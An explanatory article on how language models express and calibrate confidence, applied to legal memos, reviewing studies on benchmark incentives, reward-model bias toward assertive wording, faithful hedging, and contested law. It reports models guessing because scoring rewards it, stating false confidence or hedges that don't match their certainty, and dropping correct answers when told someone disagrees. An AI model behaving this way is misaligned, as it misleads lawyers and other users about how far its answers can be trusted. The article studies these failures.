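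Jev did less well when researchers changed the question or removed information. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on artificial business tasks, such as prioritizing customer complaints, where a rule stated in the question determines the right answer. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning moved Jev's accuracy on complaint priority by 24 percentage points. Its probabilities would have to move by the same amount to stay calibrated. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of missing legal authority, cites *TypedBench* as evidence that calibration shifts with wording. Jev was underconfident on all the main questions but overconfident on one about harmful requests, so no single correction would fix every question.

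Underconfidence can cause problems too. Sharma and colleagues set up an email filter on the assumption that missing one fraudulent message is as bad as raising 20 false alarms, which means it should flag any message with at least a 4.8% chance of being fraudulent. Jev gave almost all the legitimate messages a higher probability of fraud than that, so the filter flagged 498 of 500 emails. A firm that sets a low threshold because a missed error could be serious might likewise end up checking everything.

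In another test, they deleted the line in each complaint that gave the customer's status, which left two priority levels equally plausible. A well-calibrated model would have given each about 50%, but Jev gave its first choice 89% on average. Demir reports that Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink (2026) similarly found that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. The bakery's lawyer could therefore ask Jev whether five months of losses exceeded $200,000, supply only two months of records, and get a confident reply.

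Adding an option for "cannot be determined" helped very little in *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026). Jev chose it for 1.6% of real tasks, including only 3 of the 40 it would have got wrong. Its probabilities were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.94 on the same kind of task, so a developer would do better to set a threshold on those probabilities than to rely on Jev to choose the option. But a threshold can fail if the model is working from an outdated summary. In tests of 11 models with such summaries, AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.66, and seven models did worse than chance, meaning they tended to be more confident when wrong than when right. A law firm could run into this problem by running its checks on an AI summary of a case file instead of the file.

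How a developer divides up a question can matter as much as which model they use. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) gave Jev simple arithmetic problems with a list of answers and a "None" option. When the list contained the correct answer, Jev was right 99% of the time. When it didn't, Jev chose "None" in only 7% of cases. But when asked about each wrong answer separately, Jev rejected all of them 99% of the time.

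The names and order of the options can also affect the result. An open decision model in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.81 with ordinary labels, but this fell below 0.5 with misleading labels, even though the definitions beside them were correct. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options made Jev lose more of its correct answers than repeating the same question did. A developer can catch some of these errors by asking again with the options reordered, but both runs may give the same wrong answer.

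Good calibration on fixed choices didn't carry over to checking written answers. In *Pinocchio*, Jev rated the same 1,718 answers as the specially trained checker, but its AUROC was only 0.67 and its ECE was 0.133. It did worst on problems that required several steps of reasoning. The memo's argument from unanswered invoices to unanswered complaints is closer to those problems than to a choice between two labels.

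### Why models guess

All these methods try to detect uncertainty in an answer the model has already given. Kalai and colleagues ask why a model answers instead of saying "I don't know".

The rare facts described earlier are part of the explanation. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time after the first stage of training.

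Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage declining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than declining does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their scores will tend to pick the one that guesses. Letting the model search for sources doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises its score when the search fails.

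One proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer and to set the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should decline.

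The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see how much its behaviour would change. The threshold would also have to vary by task. A lawyer might want a case citation only at 95% confidence but welcome a possible line of argument at 30%.

### Rewarding an honest number

The threshold system rewards a model for answering at the right times. To reward it for stating accurate probabilities, developers can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the model reports the true chance that its answer is right. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

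Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model reports 0.7, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1.0, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the expected penalty rises to 0.30. Understating confidence also raises the expected penalty, to 0.25 for a report of 0.5. In general, if the true chance is p and the model reports r, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when r equals p. Accuracy scoring would give the same result for all three reports.

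ECE doesn't have this property, and unlike the Brier score, it doesn't account for discrimination. The two systems described earlier that were right on 80 of 100 statements both have an ECE of zero. But the one that marked everything 80% has a Brier score of 0.16, and the one that divided its statements into 96% and 64% has a score of 0.134.

Jenane and colleagues compared a Brier reward with one based on sampling, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each training question, they sampled several answers, measured how far the answers differed in meaning and converted the result into a probability of error. The model then saw a question and an answer it had already given, reasoned about its uncertainty and stated the probability that the answer was wrong. The closer the stated probability was to the estimate from sampling, the larger the reward. Because the answer was fixed, the model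 couldn't improve its score by answering differently.

| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, maths problems | AUROC, maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sampling-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both rewards greatly improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on factual questions, a better result than that of Wang and colleagues, whose training improved calibration but not AUROC. On maths problems, which neither version had trained on, the Brier reward did not improve calibration. A proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score for reporting its honest estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so on unfamiliar questions. The two rewards probably differed because a single right or wrong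 outcome is weak evidence of whether the chance was 60% or 90%, while a set of sampled answers gives the model a more precise target.

The sampling-based version was well calibrated on the maths problems but still not good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its training target comes from agreement between samples, so a model could learn to be confident about a mistake it makes every time. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, which was much smaller than those behind commercial products.

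### Calibration results for 2026 models

AI laboratories publish system cards and technical reports with new models, but these often leave out calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at documents for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases, and it does not cover models released later in 2026. OpenAI reported calibration results in its GPT-4 technical report, but the practice did not continue with later releases.

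Independent researchers have published some figures.

| Model and method | Task | ECE | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated confidence | 99 trivia questions | 0.048 | 0.94 | Meyer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek Flash, stated confidence | 99 trivia questions | 0.029 | 0.96 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku, stated confidence | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.056 | – | *To Jev or Not to Jev* |
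| GPT-5.6 without reasoning, stated confidence | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.075 | – | *To Jev or Not to Jev* |
| Claude Opus, stated confidence | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.087 | – | *To Jev or Not to Jev* |
| Jev 1.14, option probabilities | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.019 | – | *To Jev or Not to Jev* |

Small differences between these numbers mean little, particularly across studies. ECE depends on how researchers group the answers, and chance alone produces some error in a small sample. Meyer and colleagues divided their 99 answers into ten groups, so a single wrong answer changed a group's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues account for chance by calculating the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same number of questions. Almost every model they tested exceeded that level on almost every question, often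 several times over.

None of the figures in the table comes from a long professional answer. The nearest evidence is the biography experiment, in which DeepSeek Flash stated its confidence in each of 100 facts. Wikipedia supported 83, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported facts and 83% for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. The model gave one of the contradicted facts a confidence of at least 90%. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate, and a list of separate facts about a well-known person is much easier to check than a legal argument.

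A longer document is also more likely to contain an error. If a memo contains 20 statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A useful system therefore has to estimate its confidence in each statement separately.

To test those estimates, someone must decide whether each statement is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard this as an open research problem for free-form writing, where many different answers may be acceptable. In the bakery's memo, a researcher could check the delivery date immediately but would have to wait for the judgment to check the liability forecast. The sentence about the exclusion clause might never be marked right or wrong, because the appellate courts disagree with each other.

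## Do a model's words match how sure it is?

A confidence estimate helps the bakery's lawyer only if the memo's wording reflects it. The model's internal confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right. Separately, its wording may not match its internal confidence, as when a memo uses "clearly" for a point on which the model's own answers vary. Researchers use "faithfulness" or "faithful calibration" to mean that wording matches internal confidence.

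A model can express its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. If ten drafts of the memo all gave the same wrong limitation period, a flat statement of that period would match the model's confidence, but the bakery could still sue too late by relying on it.

### Measuring the match

Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed the usual definition in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). They divide a response into assertions and compare the decisiveness of each, meaning how certain its wording sounds, with the model's confidence in it. Most later studies estimate that confidence by sampling more answers and checking how many agree. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a text with this formula, where D is decisiveness and C is confidence:

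F = 1 − |D − C|

Suppose the memo says that the exclusion clause "clearly" does not bar recovery of lost profits. A researcher has the model answer the question ten more times. Six answers agree with the memo and four say the clause bars recovery, so C is 0.6. If "clearly" has a decisiveness of 0.95, F is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Replacing "clearly" with "probably", at a decisiveness of 0.7, would raise F to 0.9. Using "it is arguable that", at 0.5, would also raise F to 0.9, because the formula treats understatement and overstatement alike.

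The result depends on what counts as agreement. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, count an answer as disagreeing only if it contradicts the sentence. If two of the four dissenting answers had just not mentioned lost profits, C would be 0.8 and F would be 0.85 under their method.

A simple average of F can also be misleadingly high. A model that is highly confident in nearly every answer, and always sounds certain, will score close to 1 without ever hedging. To correct for this, researchers average F across levels of confidence. If those levels ran evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence a model shows, so a model whose confidence never fell below 0.6 could score about 0.8 by always sounding certain. A score of 0.7 or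 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence that a model's words match its confidence than it seems.

### How people score a model's hedges

The decisiveness figures usually come from another language model that works from human-rated examples. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings on a larger scale. They had GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers to 200 factual questions, worded to express five levels of confidence. Crowd workers then rated 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer.

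The researchers threw out ratings that were far from the average for their level, leaving 12,762 of 50,000. They tested automatic scorers on the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. A small model trained on human ratings had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using a prompt from earlier research.

Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but a filter that removes three-quarters of the ratings probably removes honest disagreement too. Tao and colleagues concede that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%. A decisiveness score therefore describes how an average reader interprets the words, and the bakery's lawyer may interpret them differently.

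### Does "likely" mean the same thing each time?

A model could use "perhaps" differently from most people and still be informative if it always used the word at about the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan tested whether 13 models did this, using 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use no more than one hedge per sentence when uncertain, then calculated the average confidence behind each hedge.

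Within one set of questions, each hedge reflected a fairly stable level of confidence. The average for a hedge differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the average from one set to another, the gap grew to 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In several models, the confidence behind a given hedge also tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate, so "likely" may signal more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one.

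Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on this measure, with a gap that rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its hedges varied so little that a reader would learn little from whether it had written "likely" or "possibly". The standard deviation across its hedges was 8% of their average, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted a sentence with no hedge as one of the expressions. When they left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking.

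A model that is given a probability and asked only for the matching word doesn't need to judge its own confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) showed nine models sets of 100 risk estimates for events such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models picked one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. A score of 1 meant that a model used every term and that stronger terms always went with higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its choices were close to published meanings of the terms. Only two other models, both from the Qwen3 family, reached 0.70.

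The test separates likelihood from confidence, as ICD 203 asks analysts to do. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on the uncertainty of the prediction, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", even when the prompt supplied the summary statistics. The test may exaggerate this weakness. Even its vaguest predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so models had little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain", but they lost marks for not using the term. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of each prediction, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

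### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check that" in their intermediate steps. Gani and colleagues tested whether this caution reflects real doubt. They studied seven models, including some without reasoning training for comparison, on mathematics, science, general reasoning and LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They estimated a model's confidence in a given step by keeping the text up to that step, generating ten continuations and counting how many were consistent with the original step. They also used two estimates from inside the model, one based on word probabilities and the other on its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text.

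Reasoning training made two small models sound much more cautious without making them less confident. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training on long worked solutions, while its confidence, measured from hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same way, from 0.88 to 0.64. The models' hesitation looks more like a style learned from the training examples than a sign of doubt.

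The results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 show why the truth of an answer needs a separate test. The model correctly answered 6% of a set of very hard expert questions and 76% of the questions in LegalBench. Its reasoning was about as decisive on the hard questions (0.68) as on LegalBench (0.67), and its sampled confidence was 0.65 on the hard questions and 0.75 on LegalBench. More faithful wording would have done little to warn a reader about the hard questions, because the model's confidence was far too high.

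Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges matched the accuracy of its answers substantially better when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens per question than when it answered immediately. The two findings are compatible, because Tao and colleagues compared final answers with the truth, while Gani and colleagues compared the working with internal confidence. A lawyer who reads the working to see how sure a system is may therefore get a less accurate impression than one who reads only the conclusion.

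All these faithfulness scores depend on how researchers estimate confidence. Across the reasoning models, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 when Gani and colleagues used word probabilities but 0.10 when they used sampling. Word probabilities partly reflect how an answer is phrased, which may explain the higher correlation. A claim that a product expresses its confidence faithfully means little unless readers know how confidence was estimated.

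### Why training favours confident wording

Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. People pick the better of two answers, many times over. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the assistant learns to leave them out.

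*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that human raters were less likely to find errors in more assertive answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with strengthening words such as "certainly", and −1.86 to hedged statements. In the human preference data used to train such models, raters were biased against hedges but did not favor strengthening words, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. The bakery's memo fits this pattern, since it does not use "clearly" or "undoubtedly" and simply states that the court will find the supplier liable.

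*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias with numbers. Every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reward models still have the problem. It tested five, including the leader on a standard ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and an unhedged wrong answer last. All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

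Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separated hedged answers from plain ones, then removed it before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models tended to favour plain wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they had got wrong.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) mainly argues that correcting one bias can create pressure elsewhere. Length may be an example. Older reward models favoured long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalize wordiness. Hedges add words, so a developer who trains an assistant to be brief may also train it to sound sure.

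### Is it enough to ask for hedges?

A law firm can't retrain a commercial model, but it can add "hedge when you are uncertain" to the prompt. Tao and colleagues compared answers with and without such an instruction on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score and compared the scores with whether the answers were correct.

| Model | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, asked to hedge | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, asked to hedge |
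|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Together, the two measures help show which answers a model hedged. Adding the same hedge to every answer, like a general disclaimer, can't improve AUROC, but it will reduce the calibration error of a model that is usually wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly on both measures, so the instruction must have made it hedge its wrong answers more than its right ones. Some of its AUROC gain may have come from declining to answer, which Tao and colleagues counted as zero confidence when they calculated AUROC. Llama 4 Maverick came closer to hedging all its answers alike, since its calibration error fell by a quarter while its AUROC stayed near chance.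 GPT-5 hardly changed.

More elaborate prompts have their own drawbacks. Liu and Cohan used a prompt from *MetaFaith* (2025) to tell models that they are good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this prompt brought models' wording, as people would read it, closer to their confidence. But in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested, the hedges became harder to tell apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread between them fell from 29% to 13% of the average. Gani and colleagues found that similar prompts barely changed the faithfulness of reasoning models, although they made the answers more accurate.

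Asking a model to hedge is worth trying, but a firm has to test the result on its own model and kind of question. The most useful test is whether the sentences that gain a hedge are wrong more often than those that don't.

### Training for faithful wording

Developers can also train a model to hedge without being asked. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-8B, measured how far the answers agreed, and trained the model on sentences worded with matching confidence. On everyday search questions, training raised the model's AUROC under an ordinary prompt from 0.50 to 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model when asked to hedge. On SimpleQA, training raised AUROC only to 0.58, less than the 0.66 achieved with the hedging prompt.

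Eikema and colleagues used a related method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). They chose hedges to match published averages of how people interpret 35 probability expressions. In later tests, the trained models tended to repeat the same hedges and sentence patterns.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating confidence from putting it into words. Metacognition means a model's ability to judge its own performance. The model first learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes. It produces a group of answers to every training question, and the agreement among them sets the target for its scores. The largest part of its reward is for scores close to that target, and smaller parts are for correct answers, scores that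 match accuracy, and following the format.

The new element is a prediction. After writing an answer, the model estimates what share of its confidence scores were close to the target. The method compares this estimate with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If eight of ten scores were close and the model predicted 70%, Z is 0.99. If it predicted 20%, Z is 0.64. When an answer is more faithful than average for its group, the method multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z, which is 1.99 in the first case and 1.64 in the second. It does not adjust answers with below-average faithfulness. Training therefore rewards a model most when it reports its confidence faithfully and correctly predicts that it has done so.

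In the second stage, another language model rewrites the answer, replacing each score with a suitable hedge. A firm could change the hedging style at this stage without repeating the training. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets covering several subjects. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
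| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training on hedged sentences (Eikema's method) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with the prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the *MetaFaith* prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, so the two small models expressed their confidence more faithfully than these much larger ones. Liu and colleagues say their method improves on standard reinforcement learning by "up to 63%". That was for Qwen3-8B, which standard reinforcement learning had failed to improve. The gain for Llama was about 9%.

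Faithfulness did not make the models reliable. After training, Llama still answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The prediction made its confidence scores more faithful but a worse guide to whether its answers were right, with a Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.20 without the prediction (lower is better). For Qwen3-8B, the prediction improved both faithfulness and the Brier score.

### "Probably" in the bakery's memo

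Suppose the lawyer asks for a new draft that marks uncertain points, and the system produces this:

> The period for suing is four years. The court will probably find the supplier liable. The bakery's lost profits are probably $240,000. The clause excluding "consequential loss" probably does not bar recovery.

The lawyer has some reason to check the three hedged sentences more closely than the first, since the difference between hedging and not hedging was the most consistent pattern Liu and Cohan found. But the three may not be equally likely to be right. The confidence behind a hedge varies with the subject, so the model may have been 90% confident about liability and 60% confident about the clause. Even if one sentence had said "likely" and another "possibly", she could not safely have used those words to rank them. The first sentence still needs checking, because a model can be confident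 about a date that is wrong.

A developer can make the word more dependable by first estimating confidence for each sentence and then having ordinary software, rather than a language model, choose the term from a fixed table. "Probably (55–80%)" would then refer to the same range in all three places. The developer would still have to check the estimates separately for forecasts, damages and points of law. Even then, the lawyer could not tell from "probably" that appellate courts disagree about the clause.

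## How can a system report that the law is contested?

According to the bakery's revised memo, the clause excluding "consequential loss" probably does not bar recovery of lost profits. The lawyer could take "probably" to mean that the system has not found the relevant decisions, that the decisions conflict, or that the court that will hear her case is likely to allow recovery. If it means the first, she should look for the decisions; if the second, prepare for both readings; and if the third, work out what settlement to accept.

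### Sure of the split, unsure of the result

Legal authority is split when courts of comparable standing have decided the same legal question differently. A system that has read the conflicting decisions on the exclusion clause might put the probability that the split exists at 95%, since it could have misread one of them. It might also put the probability that the bakery's court will allow lost profits at 50%. These figures are consistent because the split concerns past decisions, while the bakery's case is still undecided.

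A system that had found no decisions might also estimate 50%, but a few hours of legal research could move its estimate close to 0% or 100%. The same research probably wouldn't change the informed system's estimate.

A claim that courts are split is easier to test than a forecast, because anyone can read the decisions and compare them. Some apparent splits will turn out not to be real. The courts may have interpreted differently worded clauses, or a higher court may since have overruled one of the decisions.

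### Is there a right answer to be confident about?

The lawyer might still want to know which reading of the clause is correct, regardless of how courts have ruled so far. Whether she can learn that from a percentage depends on an old dispute in legal philosophy.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have a clear core and uncertain edges. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers roller skates. Hart thought that in such cases the existing rules don't determine an answer, so the judge has to choose one. The judge should have good reasons, but the choice makes new law. On this view, if a system is "60% confident that the clause allows lost profits" in such a case, no legal fact makes that claim right or wrong until a court with authority decides. The system could still be confident that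 the existing rules leave the question open, or about which reading a particular court will choose.

Ronald Dworkin attacked this view in his 1975 essay "Hard Cases" and in later books. He thought judges remain bound by law even when no explicit rule settles a case, because law also contains principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. He held that the right answer is the one that best fits and justifies the legal system's past decisions as a whole. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who could work it out. Real judges disagree about the answer, and in Dworkin's view some are mistaken.

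For Dworkin, then, 60% confidence makes sense as a belief about the law itself, and it can differ from the forecast of how a court will rule. A system might rate the bakery's argument as the better one and still predict that the bakery will lose, because the local court has tended to favour the supplier's reading.

The dispute between Hart and Dworkin affects how researchers should mark a model's answers. Many tests treat the court's actual decision as the right answer. If Hart is correct, there was no right answer before the ruling, so these tests measure only how well a model predicts a judge's choice. If Dworkin is correct, a right answer did exist, but a dissenting judge may have found it when the court did not.

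A system can report that the law is contested without taking a side between Hart and Dworkin. Both could accept that two courts have read the clause differently and that a particular court is likely to prefer one reading. If the system then recommends a reading, it can give its reasons and leave out the percentage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also leave the philosophical question open, but they observe that even judges committed to following the text mostly accept that legal materials sometimes fail to settle a case.

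### What to put in the report

A lawyer reading that courts disagree needs to see how the disagreement applies to her case. The report should therefore begin with the exact legal question, because courts that appear to disagree have often answered different questions. It should then identify the court whose decisions bind the trial judge and whether that court has ruled. In the US federal system, each regional court of appeals, called a circuit, binds the trial courts in its region, while decisions from other circuits are only persuasive. The report should then list the courts on each side, with dates and any later history, such as an overruling or an amendment to the statute. The forecast of the outcome should go on a separate line at the end. The system should also give the date its coverage of the law ends.

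Suppose a landlord in New York openly rents a flat to a tenant he knows is in the country unlawfully. A federal statute, 8 U.S.C. § 1324, makes it a crime to harbor such a person, and the landlord asks whether harboring requires intent. His question is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify which mental state he means. The statute requires the defendant to know that the person is in the country unlawfully or to recklessly disregard that fact. Courts have disagreed about whether the prosecution must also prove a further intention, such as helping the person avoid detection.

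The entry below shows the form. It uses a selection of decisions up to 2018, so a lawyer would have to update it before relying on it.

> A federal court in New York would very probably require the prosecution to prove that the landlord intended to help his tenant avoid detection, unless the law has changed since 2018. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind that court, required in *Vargas-Cordon* (2013) an intention to help the person remain in the country and to help prevent detection. The Ninth Circuit held in *Acosta de Evans* (1976) that giving shelter was enough, but in *Tydingco* (2018) it required an intention to violate the law. The Fifth Circuit, in *Shum* (2007), asked whether the defendant's conduct tended substantially to help the person remain unlawfully, without requiring an intention to conceal. This answer covers the law only to the end of 2018, and any later decisions or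 amendments are unknown.

The disagreement between circuits hardly affects this landlord, because the court that binds his trial judge has ruled. A landlord in a circuit with no ruling would need the same list of courts but a much less confident forecast. The line on coverage is a plain "I do not know", which shows the lawyer what to look up first.

Dates also matter, because a system that found only the 1976 decision would have put the Ninth Circuit on the wrong side. The exact wording of each test matters too. Someone could intend to break the law without intending to hide anyone, so the Second and Ninth Circuits agree less closely than a count of "intent required" would suggest. The lawyer still has to open each decision, because legal research tools can cite real cases for points those cases do not support.

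### Do changing answers reveal a contested point?

A system might detect contested points of law by putting the same question to a model repeatedly. If the model sometimes decides for one side and sometimes for the other, the law may be unsettled. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often models give different answers to identical legal questions, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models then answered each question 20 times, on settings meant to make their output as repeatable as possible.

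| Model | Questions on which it chose each party at least once | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and their rates may differ. But the results show that repeating a question can miss most contested law. Every question had divided a panel of judges, so a perfect detector would have flagged all 500. Checking whether Claude's answers changed would have flagged 53. On the other 447, Claude chose the same party all 20 times, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that the law is settled.

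Most of the instability was specific to each model rather than a result of how difficult the questions were. A question's stability in one model was only weakly correlated with its stability in another (0.12 to 0.18). All three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, so the questions do explain a little of the instability. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that some of it may come from the hardware, because companies spread requests over many servers and tiny rounding differences can change a close answer.

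A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers from a model found no unsound analysis in either answer. The answers in each pair differed in the weight they gave to the same considerations. One question concerned a limit on commercial speech, which had to be no broader than necessary. One answer upheld the limit as meeting this standard, and the other struck it down as too broad. Such a pair could help a lawyer prepare both sides of an argument.

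The experiment included no settled questions, so it cannot show how often changing answers would wrongly suggest that settled law is contested. A dissent also differs from split authority, because a two-to-one panel ruling normally binds the trial courts in that circuit, however good the dissent.

Models' answers vary far more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a car's satellite navigation system counts as an "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed that the policy covered the loss, and some asked whether the policy did *not* cover it. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one version produced a different answer from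 the others. The share of disputes that one large Llama model treated as covered changed by 46 percentage points when the question switched from "do you agree that the loss is covered?" to "do you agree that it is not covered?".

Some of these versions are hard for people to follow, especially those that ask whether the model disagrees with a negative statement, so Purushothama and colleagues also counted the results without the four most troublesome versions. Even then, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases. Most of the models were small and had little training beyond learning to follow instructions. GPT-4 was steadier, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes.

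Telling a model that someone disagrees with it is no better as a test of whether the law is contested. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, leaving out those that experts had labelled as uncertain. They gave the model an excerpt meant to settle each question. After it answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the prompt called it a specialist.

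Changing answers when challenged can easily make an accurate model less accurate. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and abandons 10% of those correct answers, it adds nine errors and has to correct nine of its ten original mistakes to break even. When a supposed specialist disagreed, the accuracy of the five main models fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. In a smaller test that included newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 corrected enough mistakes to avoid losing accuracy. The models changed their answers even on questions with clear answers, so a lawyer who asks "are you sure?" and gets a different answer learns very little about whether the law is contested.

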